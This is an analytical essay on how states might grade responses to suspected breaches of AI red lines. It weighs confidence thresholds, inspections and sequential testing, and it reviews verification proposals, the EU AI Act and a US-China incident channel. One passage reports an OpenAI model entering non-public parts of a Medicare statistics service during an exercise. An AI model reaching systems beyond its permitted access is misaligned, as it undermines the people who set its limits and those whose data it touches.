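# Graded responses to suspected breaches of AI red lines: matching severity to confidence

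## Two kinds of error and the choice of a single threshold

A red line for AI is an AI behaviour or use that states have agreed, or might agree, to prohibit outright. Such an agreement needs someone to check compliance, and they will sometimes find evidence that suggests a violation without proving it. For these cases, proposals for graded responses tie the severity of states' response to how sure they are that the violation happened.

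A data centre's operator might declare ordinary commercial work to a verifier, the body or state that checks compliance. If for three weeks the site draws far more electricity than that work should need, the extra load could come from a training run that the agreement bans, a lawful job that somebody forgot to declare, or a new batch of chips under test.

Such a puzzle could plausibly arise with power use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, and they count power readings among the useful signals. Even aggregate readings allow an accurate estimate of how much computing a site has done. They may also help distinguish kinds of workload, depending on how fine the readings are and how developers are building AI at the time. Finer readings put the host's secrets at risk, because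 someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second can, under certain conditions, extract the data it is processing. A state may therefore have a legitimate reason to share only coarse readings, even though these leave room for doubt. Coarse readings also measure the size of a computation rather than what the resulting model can do.

More access would not remove all doubt. Harack and colleagues warn that a verifier who could inspect everything entering and leaving a data centre still would not fully understand what it meant. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on patchy evidence.

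A breach finding is an official conclusion that a party has crossed a red line. Confidence is the probability that a breach has occurred, given the available evidence. An evidentiary threshold is the level of confidence that states require before they may take a given response. States that decide how to respond on uncertain evidence can make two kinds of error. A false positive is treating a compliant party as a violator, and a false negative is failing to act against a real violator.

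Confidence is easy to overestimate when violations are rare. In an invented example, an agreement covers 200 data centres, and 10 of them host a banned run. The suspicious power pattern appears at 8 of those 10 and at 19 of the 190 lawful sites. Only 8 of the 27 sites with the pattern are violators, so confidence that any one of them is violating the agreement should be about 30%, even though the pattern is eight times as common among violators as among lawful sites.

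In practice the verifier would have to guess how many sites were cheating. A rival state that believed 40 of the 200 sites were hosting banned runs, rather than 10, would use the same meter and put the chance that a flagged site was cheating at 67%. Two governments can therefore agree on every reading and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

### Sanction or do nothing

Suppose states can respond to a suspected breach only by sanctioning the suspected party or doing nothing. For illustration, we assign a loss of 100 to a missed breach, which covers the danger from the banned system and the damage to the agreement when a breach goes unpunished. Sanctioning an innocent party has a loss of 50, which covers the harm to that party and the chance that it stops cooperating. Correct decisions have a loss of zero.

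Write p for confidence. Doing nothing goes wrong only if there was a breach, so its expected cost is 100p. Sanctioning goes wrong only if there was none, so its expected cost is 50(1 − p). Sanctioning is the better choice when

50(1 − p) < 100p, which means p > 50/150, or one third.

At the data centre, with confidence at 30%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 30 and sanctioning has an expected loss of 35. The rule is therefore to do nothing, despite a nearly one in three chance that a banned run is going ahead. If confidence were 40%, the rule would be to sanction a party that is more likely innocent than guilty. Both choices are uncomfortable, and the expected loss of the better option is highest at the threshold, where both options come to about 33.

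In general, the confidence threshold equals the harm from a false accusation divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a missed breach, so only the ratio of the two matters. States that insist on 90% confidence before they sanction anyone are in effect treating a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed breach. That might be defensible for a sanction that could start a war, but it is harder to defend if the missed breach could be a catastrophe.

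The example favors sanctions by assuming that correct decisions leave no harm, which means that a sanction on a guilty party must stop the harm completely. If sanctions work only in part, so that a harm of 40 remains even when they fall on a guilty party, the threshold rises from one third to 50/110, or about 45%, because there is less to gain from acting.

A lower threshold would catch more violators but also more innocent parties. Suppose, in another invented example, that there are 100 suspicious cases. Confidence is 10% in 40 of them, 30% in 30, 60% in 20, and 90% in the last 10. If those figures are accurate, the cases include 34 real breaches and 66 innocent parties. The table compares the results of four thresholds, using the same costs as above.

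| Threshold for sanctions | Parties sanctioned | False accusations | Missed breaches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 1 | 25 | 2,550 |
| One third | 30 | 9 | 13 | 1,750 |
| 20% | 60 | 30 | 4 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 100 | 66 | 0 | 3,300 |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to one third catches 12 more violators and wrongly punishes 8 more innocent parties, which reduces the total harm under the weights given to the two errors. Lowering it further to 20% catches another 9 violators but punishes 21 more innocent parties, and the total harm rises. The trade-off worsens because each reduction adds cases with weaker evidence, where a larger share of the suspects are innocent. A threshold of one third produces the least total harm of any single threshold, but it still punishes 9 innocent parties and misses 13 breaches.

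Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence that moves cases with a 30% probability of a breach closer to 0% or 100%.

States will also disagree about how much weight to give each error. A government that most fears a runaway AI system might put a missed breach at 400 and keep a false accusation at 50, which gives a threshold of 11%. A government that expects to be accused might put a false accusation at 150 and a missed breach at 100, which gives 60%. If a treaty sets a single threshold, its parties have to settle this disagreement in advance for every future case.

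The alternative is to add responses between doing nothing and imposing sanctions, such as a formal question, a request for records or closer monitoring. Each response then has its own threshold, which is low for steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and high for sanctions.

### How sure, and how bad

A response can be graded by confidence, so that it depends on how sure states are that a breach occurred, or by gravity, so that it depends on how bad the breach would be. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a list of responses from mild to severe.

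The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples differ enormously in gravity. One is a ban on systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human. Another is a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. (The organisers offer these as illustrations and do not endorse any particular list.)

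Suppose the verifier is 95% sure that a company in one country runs an undisclosed chatbot, and 15% sure that a laboratory in another is building a self-improving system. The laboratory's breach would be far more serious. A state that grades its response only by severity might therefore impose its harshest penalty on a party that is probably innocent, while a state that grades only by confidence might treat the laboratory as less urgent than the chatbot.

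The formula includes both confidence, which is p, and gravity, which enters through the harm of a missed breach. If missing an undisclosed chatbot does 10 units of harm and a false accusation still does 50, sanctions need 83% confidence. If missing a self-improving system does 1,000, they need just under 5%. Taken literally, the formula would justify sanctions against both parties in the example, including a laboratory that is 85% likely to be innocent. Many people will find that hard to accept, and an accused state would find it harder still. A response short of sanctions also looks most attractive in this sort of case. In the response ladders in the rest of this discussion, each more severe step requires more confidence, and gravity can raise or lower the thresholds but cannot replace evidence.

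### Where international red lines stand in December 2026

No binding worldwide agreement prohibits any AI behaviour or use outright. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons still apply to someone who uses AI to make such weapons, but they are not rules about AI.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists several partial rules that come closer. The European Union's AI Act makes certain AI applications illegal inside the EU. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it imposes only a general duty to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement comes closest to a red line between the two leading AI powers, but it is a political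 statement, and no body verifies compliance.

The most developed attempt to negotiate a binding prohibition concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. It stalled on 21 November 2026. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

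For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the nearest recent text is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a set of promises. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. It commits developers to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and all signatories to work on shared evaluation methods and incident reporting. It does not list prohibitions, and neither the United States nor China signed it. CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

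Demand for something firmer has grown quickly, but proposals differ. The petition's organisers and more than 300 prominent individual signatories asked governments for an agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also used the phrase "red lines" in September and paired it with independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission made a broader appeal for oversight that month, asking for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

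In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By 1 December, ministers from EU countries had proposed a global agreement to control the development of AI (Charter 97, *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which such an agreement would constrain, are also asking for limits (Euronews, *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI*, 2026).

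The petition's organisers go furthest in describing how a treaty might work. They want a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, an independent oversight body, and severe penalties imposed by national regulators for violations. They do not say how sure anyone would have to be of a violation before penalties apply, or what should happen to a suspected party in the meantime.

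## Response ladders proposed or adopted for AI

Four texts supply parts of the procedure that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lacks. Two are proposals by researchers, one is a European law, and one is a promise by the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Only the European law is a working response ladder today, and it applies to companies rather than states.

A ladder starts with steps that are easy to take and reverse, and rises to the severe ones, sanctions and force. The practical questions about any step are what triggers it, who decides, how fast it happens and whether anyone can undo it. None of the four texts ties a step to a stated probability that a breach has occurred.

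### Five options for an unclear finding

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Most of the report is about detection, but a short appendix covers what a verifier should do with inconclusive evidence, such as a whistleblower's tip, an intelligence report, or a test result that could have an innocent explanation.

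Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start well before reliable chip monitoring, so an early agreement would rely heavily on the hints these provide.

The mildest of the five options Baker and colleagues describe is a request for clarification, which leaves little to undo if the suspicion is wrong. They point to arms control, where scholars have recommended a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguities promptly.

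The verifier could then open a focused investigation of a particular organisation, site, activity or group of employees. It would use its ordinary methods more intensively, by sampling more chips, interviewing more staff, assigning more analysts or running new tests. No verifier would have the resources to treat every site this way. The burden of an investigation also gives honest parties a reason to keep good records, since an operator investigated after forgetting to declare a lawful job would want to avoid a repeat. Baker and colleagues expect the investigation to resolve at least part of the doubt even if it finds nothing, though how much it resolves depends on how likely it was to detect a real violation.

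The next step is more intrusive verification, which is harder to reverse because the verifier's staff will remember what they learn even after they go home. In normal times, a compliance test would ideally reveal only a yes or a no, so that the verifier learns none of the host's secrets. Under suspicion, and with the host's cooperation, the test could reveal more, though even a few kilobytes might give away an algorithm or some training data. People could also examine declarations that normally only automated programs see. The host's own employees would do this first, and the verifier's staff might eventually read the host's code.

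In extreme cases the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, a temporary halt to a suspected activity while it investigates, with no finding of guilt. The host would switch off some or all of its compute clusters, the connected groups of AI chips that can train or run large models. A pause assures the verifier that no banned run is continuing on the declared machines, but not on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues warn of a high economic cost. The host can restart its chips later but cannot recover the lost time. A pause might also come too late.

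Their last option is a partial penalty, in which the enforcing states impose part of a punishment or impose it with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing many small violations that add up to a serious one but are each too unclear to punish. Penalising a party that may be innocent needs a separate argument that it is fair.

Baker and colleagues list these options without deadlines or confidence levels. They order them by how severely each would affect the suspect. They reserve the pause for extreme cases, so its use depends at least partly on how serious the suspected breach is. A suspected self-improving system might justify a pause, but an undisclosed chatbot would not.

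Several of the options also depend on the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Other states could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. A suspect's failure to answer a question would then raise confidence that it had committed a breach and help justify the next step.

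### A draft treaty with deadlines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed much more detailed procedures. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete draft agreement with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI has since published a *Summary* (2026) for general readers, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in the proceedings of a conference that July. The provisions discussed here are from the November 2025 text.

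The main red line would be a ban on any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do the daily work.

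Under Article XI, a dispute starts when one party raises a concern about another, even if the situation is only "ambiguous". That other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suspect that even five days may be too long for AI.

A complainant that is not satisfied with the explanation can turn to the Council. The Council may share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents, or hold closed technical sessions. It may also order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party or the verifier suspects. The host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles as they leave.

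The host has some protection. Both the host and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable candidates to prevent stalling. Inspectors may share only information relevant to the agreement. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

That cap prevents harassment, but inspections in a large country could reach it quickly. Suppose intelligence agencies identify 27 suspicious buildings in one country, 8 of which hide banned clusters. If the Council chose 20 of the buildings at random, about two of those 8 would go uninspected until the following year.

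The deadlines also have a gap, because they bind the suspect but not the Council, which has no time limit for deciding whether to inspect. A complaint that went through every stage could lead to an inspection in six days if the Council decided at once, but if the Council kept delaying, the inspection might never happen.

If the Council finds a breach, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues set no evidentiary threshold for finding a breach.

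Earlier articles contain two kinds of pause. The technical body may halt an approved training run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. Under Article VII, owners must also switch off their chips whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. This requires no evidence of a breach. The data centre with three weeks of unexplained power use could have to shut down until someone explained it. That is a low threshold for an expensive step, and an honest operator with poor monitoring equipment would face the same shutdown as a cheat.

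### The suspect's veto

The Council can act only by consensus, so the United States could block a challenge inspection of a suspected hidden cluster in Nevada, and China could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. Either country could also block a breach finding against itself and the measures that would follow. Both must also agree to act against a third country, so either could protect a friendly government.

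No such agreement can work without these two states, and neither is likely to sign a text that lets its rival search military sites at will. Scher and colleagues designed the Council around these constraints. Their proposal also lets each state check on the other through its own intelligence agencies and gives both everything the technical body learns, unfiltered. Inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored training run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse.

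These arrangements help a great deal at declared sites, where the rival already has people on site. They help much less at undeclared sites, which have no resident inspectors or meters and are where challenge inspections matter most. Even at declared sites, each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which on a plain reading include an order to pause a run.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. In the MIRI draft, silence or deadlock prevents the inspection.

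The text from which the draft developed had no veto. *Article X* of a related treaty, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 24-hour deadline and cap of 20 but requires only a majority of its council. The later draft moved power from a central international body towards the United States and China.

In a two-member Council, a majority requires both votes, so restoring majority rule would not fix the problem by itself. The Council would need at least a third member to outvote a suspect, and that member's loyalties would then decide the matter. Barring the suspect from the vote, as the Convention does, would let the accuser in a two-member Council order inspections alone, with the annual cap as the main restraint.

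The draft already contains a model for a compromise. When delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body may immediately tighten certain limits, such as those on the size of training runs, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves an extension. A similar power over inspections would let inspectors enter before any dispute about the inspection is settled. If the suspicion proved wrong, the suspect would lose some secrets, but a strike would do it much more harm.

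### "Credible information" and "credible evidence"

A challenge inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Protective Actions require "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Scher and colleagues define neither phrase. Credible evidence is well short of proof, even if "evidence" could be read to mean more than "information", perhaps something that others can examine rather than a tip. Yet it would be enough to move beyond an inspection visit to Protective Actions, which could start a war.

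The earlier formula suggests how far apart the two thresholds might be. Suppose a missed breach does 100 units of harm. If inspecting an innocent host does 2 units of harm and striking one does 900, states should inspect at about 2% confidence but wait for 90% before striking.

Article II lowers the burden of proof further by requiring states to assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore needs credible evidence of an oversized training run but does not have to prove intent. The assumption would apply even to a company that secretly repeated DeepSeek's V3 run.

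The agreement even requires less approval for more severe responses. A challenge inspection needs the approval of both Council members, while any party may take Protective Actions on its own judgement. If China blocks an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States cannot use the agreement's main tool for improving its evidence, but it may still strike. The two governments then face a choice between a severe response and none, which the early steps were meant to prevent.

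The draft restrains the use of force. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state that takes them must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first. But the draft lifts this requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that believes a rival is close to superintelligence will think it is in one. The Council reviews each action afterwards, too late to undo a bombing. It needs consensus to condemn an action, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

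Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so in their view the harm from a missed breach far exceeds the harm from a mistaken strike. If a missed breach does 100,000 units of harm rather than 100, the same formula puts the threshold for the strike below 1%, and "credible evidence" starts to seem a cautious standard. They also argue that states will defend themselves with or without a clause, and that explicit terms strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder. This second argument has some merit even for a reader who doubts the first. It supports writing down the conditions for using force, but it does not explain why the written condition should be so weak.

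*Article XII* of the related treaty also allows Protective Actions to begin on "credible evidence", so the wording is at least not an error introduced between the two texts. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as an illustration and call many of its numbers guesses. MIRI's 2025 research agenda on AI governance lists the shape of the escalation ladder as an open question.

### Europe's ladder for AI companies

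The European Union's AI Act contains a response ladder for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These companies must document their models, and the makers of the most capable ones must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms across the EU. These are duties rather than red lines, and the Act's outright bans are mostly enforced separately by national authorities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use the ladder since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office.

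Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the most capable class. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

The Commission can also start without an alert. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a company is complying, even if it suspects no breach. Before it sends a demand, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in effect a formal conversation in which the company can explain itself.

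Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. It can ask for access to the model and even its source code, and can bring in outside experts. This resembles the intrusive verification that Baker and colleagues describe and has the same drawback: a company cannot take back what officials have learned, even though the Act requires them to keep it confidential.

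Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This lets both sides end a dispute without a breach finding, an option neither research proposal spells out.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a company under Article 101, but only after it has shared its preliminary findings, heard the company's reply, and found that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine, so a company has a way to recover money it should not have paid.

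The Act raises the evidence required at each step more clearly than the other texts do, from a reason to suspect, to a substantiated concern, to a finding of fault. Oddly, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model without meeting the evidence requirement that applies to a request to reduce risk. The request need only be "necessary and appropriate". This gap is less alarming than the one in the MIRI draft, because general principles of EU law still require proportionality and a company can put a withdrawn model back on sale, though it may have lost customers by then.

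The Act deals better with obstruction than either research proposal. A company that ignores a demand for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model can be fined for that alone, even if the Commission never proves the violation it first suspected. The Act is looser on deadlines, because the Commission sets one for the company in each request but has none itself.

States could copy this ladder's wording more easily than they could reproduce its authority. Companies answer the Commission because they want to sell in Europe and because European courts will enforce its decisions. No institution has comparable power over the United States or China.

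### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of it, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By 26 September both governments had announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, which appear together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. The accompanying summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), so the channel is not tied to any agreed red line.

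On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

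The omissions matter in practice. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and Chinese officials whether to believe it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

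The channel also relies on the state that had the incident to report it, whereas the ladders from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and colleagues start with a question from the suspicious state. Neither government has announced a penalty for silence. A government might call about a developer that crossed a line by accident, but it would have no reason to report its own cheating.

A channel like this could still become a first step, but only if the two governments gave each other the right to ask questions through it and set a deadline for answers. The 36 hours and five days in the MIRI draft would be a reasonable start. Scher and colleagues place secure lines between officials early in a six-stage path towards their agreement, before any verified limits on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might begin with exchanges of non-sensitive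 technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow it.

The dialogue was supposed to develop these details. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that China had announced another round for November, but by 17 November neither government had given a separate date. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had expected their meeting to advance the dialogue, but it was not itself a round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

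| Text | What opens the early steps | What opens the severest step | Who decides | Deadlines | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues (proposal) | An unclear finding | Partial penalty: an unclear finding, at no stated confidence | The verifier, with the host's cooperation for deeper access; the enforcing states for penalties | None | Exposed secrets; time lost in a pause |
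| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | A concern for questions; "credible information" for inspections | Protective Actions: "credible evidence" | Any party for questions; the US and China together for inspections; any one party for Protective Actions | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain, 24 hours to open a site; none for the Council | Deaths and retaliation after a strike |
| EU AI Act (in force, for companies) | A need to assess compliance, or experts' "reason to suspect" | Fine: a finding of intent or negligence. Recall: "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission, subject to the courts | Set in each request | Exposed secrets; customers lost during a recall |
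| US–China channel (agreed, details unpublished) | A "serious incident", undefined | No severe step | The state that had the incident | None published | A warning that the other side misreads |

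## The case that a ladder eases the dilemma

Supporters of response ladders argue that the choice between a false accusation and a missed breach is harsh only when states have just two responses and cannot learn more before choosing. If states can easily learn more, they should usually do that first. Adding even one step changes the earlier example, in which a missed breach is a loss of 100 and a sanction on an innocent party is a loss of 50.

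### Adding an inspection

Suppose the verifier can inspect a suspected site at a cost of 2, which covers the inspectors' time and the disruption to the host. The inspection detects 80% of breaches but also wrongly flags 10% of compliant parties. States impose sanctions if the inspectors report a breach and drop the matter otherwise.

The expected cost of inspecting has three parts. The visit costs 2 whatever the inspectors find. With probability p there is a breach, and the inspectors miss one breach in five, which adds 0.2 × 100 × p, or 20p. With probability 1 − p the party is innocent, and the inspectors wrongly flag one innocent party in ten, which adds 0.1 × 50 × (1 − p), or 5(1 − p). The total is

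2 + 20p + 5(1 − p) = 7 + 15p.

Doing nothing still has an expected loss of 100p, so inspecting is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 7/85, or about 8%. Sanctioning at once has an expected loss of 50(1 − p), so inspecting is better than sanctioning as long as p is below 43/65, or about 66%. States should therefore do nothing when p is below 8%, inspect when it is between 8% and 66%, and sanction at once when it is higher.

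| Confidence | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of inspecting | Cost of sanctioning now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 7.75 | 47.5 | Do nothing |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 40 | Inspect |
| 30% | 30 | 11.5 | 35 | Inspect |
| 50% | 50 | 14.5 | 25 | Inspect |
| 80% | 80 | 19 | 10 | Sanction now |

With only two responses, states did nothing until they were 33% confident of a breach. With the ladder, they start to act at 8%, but they need twice as much confidence as before to impose sanctions without checking first. At 20% confidence, the expected loss from the best choice falls from 20 to 10.

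At the data centre with three weeks of unexplained power use, confidence that a breach had occurred was 30%. Out of 1,000 such sites, 300 would be in breach, and inspectors would flag 240 of them, along with 70 of the 700 compliant ones. A positive result would raise confidence to 240/310, or 77%, and a clean result would lower it to 60/690, or about 9%. Either result would make the states' decision easier.

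Adding inspections also improves the outcome in the 100 suspicious cases described earlier. Under the best single threshold, states punished 9 innocent parties and missed 13 breaches, at a total cost of 1,750. With inspections, they would immediately sanction the 10 parties at 90% confidence and inspect the other 90. On average, they would punish 7.5 innocent parties and miss 5 breaches, at a total cost of 1,055, including 180 for the inspections. Both kinds of error would become less common, which no adjustment to a single threshold could achieve.

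The size of these gains depends on invented numbers, and an expensive, uninformative or slow inspection would help less or not at all.

### Governments that disagree

An inspection can also help governments agree on what to do next. In the earlier example, two governments weighed the errors differently, so one had a sanctions threshold of 11% confidence and the other had a threshold of 60%. At 25% confidence, the first would impose sanctions and the second would do nothing.

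If both governments can inspect, the same calculation implies that the first would do so when confidence in a breach is between 2% and 34%, and the second when it is between 18% and 86%. At 25%, both would inspect. They would still disagree at many other levels of confidence, but never so far that one would want sanctions while the other wanted to do nothing.

A ladder also makes disagreements about the facts easier to manage. The two governments that read the same power meter put the chance of a breach at 30% and 67%. For the more suspicious government, immediate sanctions have an expected loss of 16.7 and an inspection has one of 17, so it would give up almost nothing by agreeing to inspect first. For a treaty between rivals, this may matter more than the reduction in expected loss in any one case, because states that cannot agree on a response may not respond at all.

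### Checking more than once

A single inspection can still lead to sanctions against a party that is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. If confidence starts at 10%, a positive result raises it only to 47%, but that is above one third, so the calculation favours sanctions if no further step is available.

A second inspection would be a better response if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two positive results would raise confidence from 10% to 88%. In 1,000 cases like this, requiring both before imposing sanctions would reduce false accusations from 90 to 9 but increase missed breaches from 20 to 36. The expected cost per case would fall from 8.5 to 6.4.

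Statisticians worked out the theory of such repeated checks during the Second World War. A US Navy officer had complained that fixed firing tests wasted ammunition, because an experienced observer could often see early which of two methods was better. The problem reached the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) gave a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator decides in advance what risk of each error to accept, and the number of observations depends on the results.

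Suppose states accept a 1% risk of sanctioning an innocent party and a 5% risk of clearing a guilty one. Inspections come back positive 80% of the time at a guilty site and 10% of the time at an innocent one, so a positive result is 8 times as likely at a guilty site. A clean result is 4.5 times as likely at an innocent site (90% against 20%). Under Wald's method, states would multiply the ratios from successive visits. They would impose sanctions once the evidence favoured guilt by 95 to 1 (95% divided by 1%), and close the case once it favoured innocence by about 20 to 1 (99% divided by 5%). Three positive results in a row would lead to sanctions, and two clean results in a row would close the case. An innocent party would therefore have an 81% chance of being cleared after two visits.

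Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof covers a choice between two precisely specified possibilities, and most disputes about a data centre are less clear-cut. The method could still suit rival governments because its limits of 95 to 1 and 20 to 1 do not depend on how suspicious anyone was at the start. To adopt them, two governments would only have to agree on which risks of error to accept, not on how many sites are in breach.

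Wald's simplest calculations treat each observation as independent. Inspectors who return to the same building with the same instruments may repeat the same mistake, so the second result would add little. A different kind of check would be better. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Only the last three are likely to be ready for an early agreement.

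### Declining to decide

Engineers faced a related problem with machines that read printed characters. A machine that has to name every character will guess at smudged ones. In two papers from 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), C. K. Chow showed when a machine should decline to answer and leave the character to someone else. The simplest version of his rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful and correct answers do no harm. The machine should then decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the ratio of the harm from declining to the harm from an error. If declining is a tenth as harmful as an error, the machine should answer only when its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right.

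Chow's reasoning gives the red-line example a middle range much like the one for inspections. Suppose sending a case to an expert panel carries a fixed expected loss of 12, which covers both the panel's work and its occasional mistakes. Doing nothing has a lower expected loss only when confidence is below 12%, and immediate sanctions only when confidence is above 76%. States should send every case between those levels to the panel. If the panel's expected loss were above 33, states should never use it, because one of the two original responses would always have a lower one.

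*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. This is a problem for AI agreements, which have no record of past breaches to base estimates on. Even if states agreed on all the costs, they could treat 8% and 66% as rough guides at best.

### Evidence that only the suspect holds

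Courts face a version of this problem that is closer to arms control, because the accused often holds the evidence. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) examines how a legal system should decide, at each stage of a case, whether to end it or continue and learn more. In US civil lawsuits, a judge can dismiss a weak complaint before the plaintiff gains access to the defendant's documents. A judge who demands strong evidence at that point shuts out victims whose proof is in the defendant's files, but one who demands almost none lets baseless suits impose heavy costs on blameless defendants.

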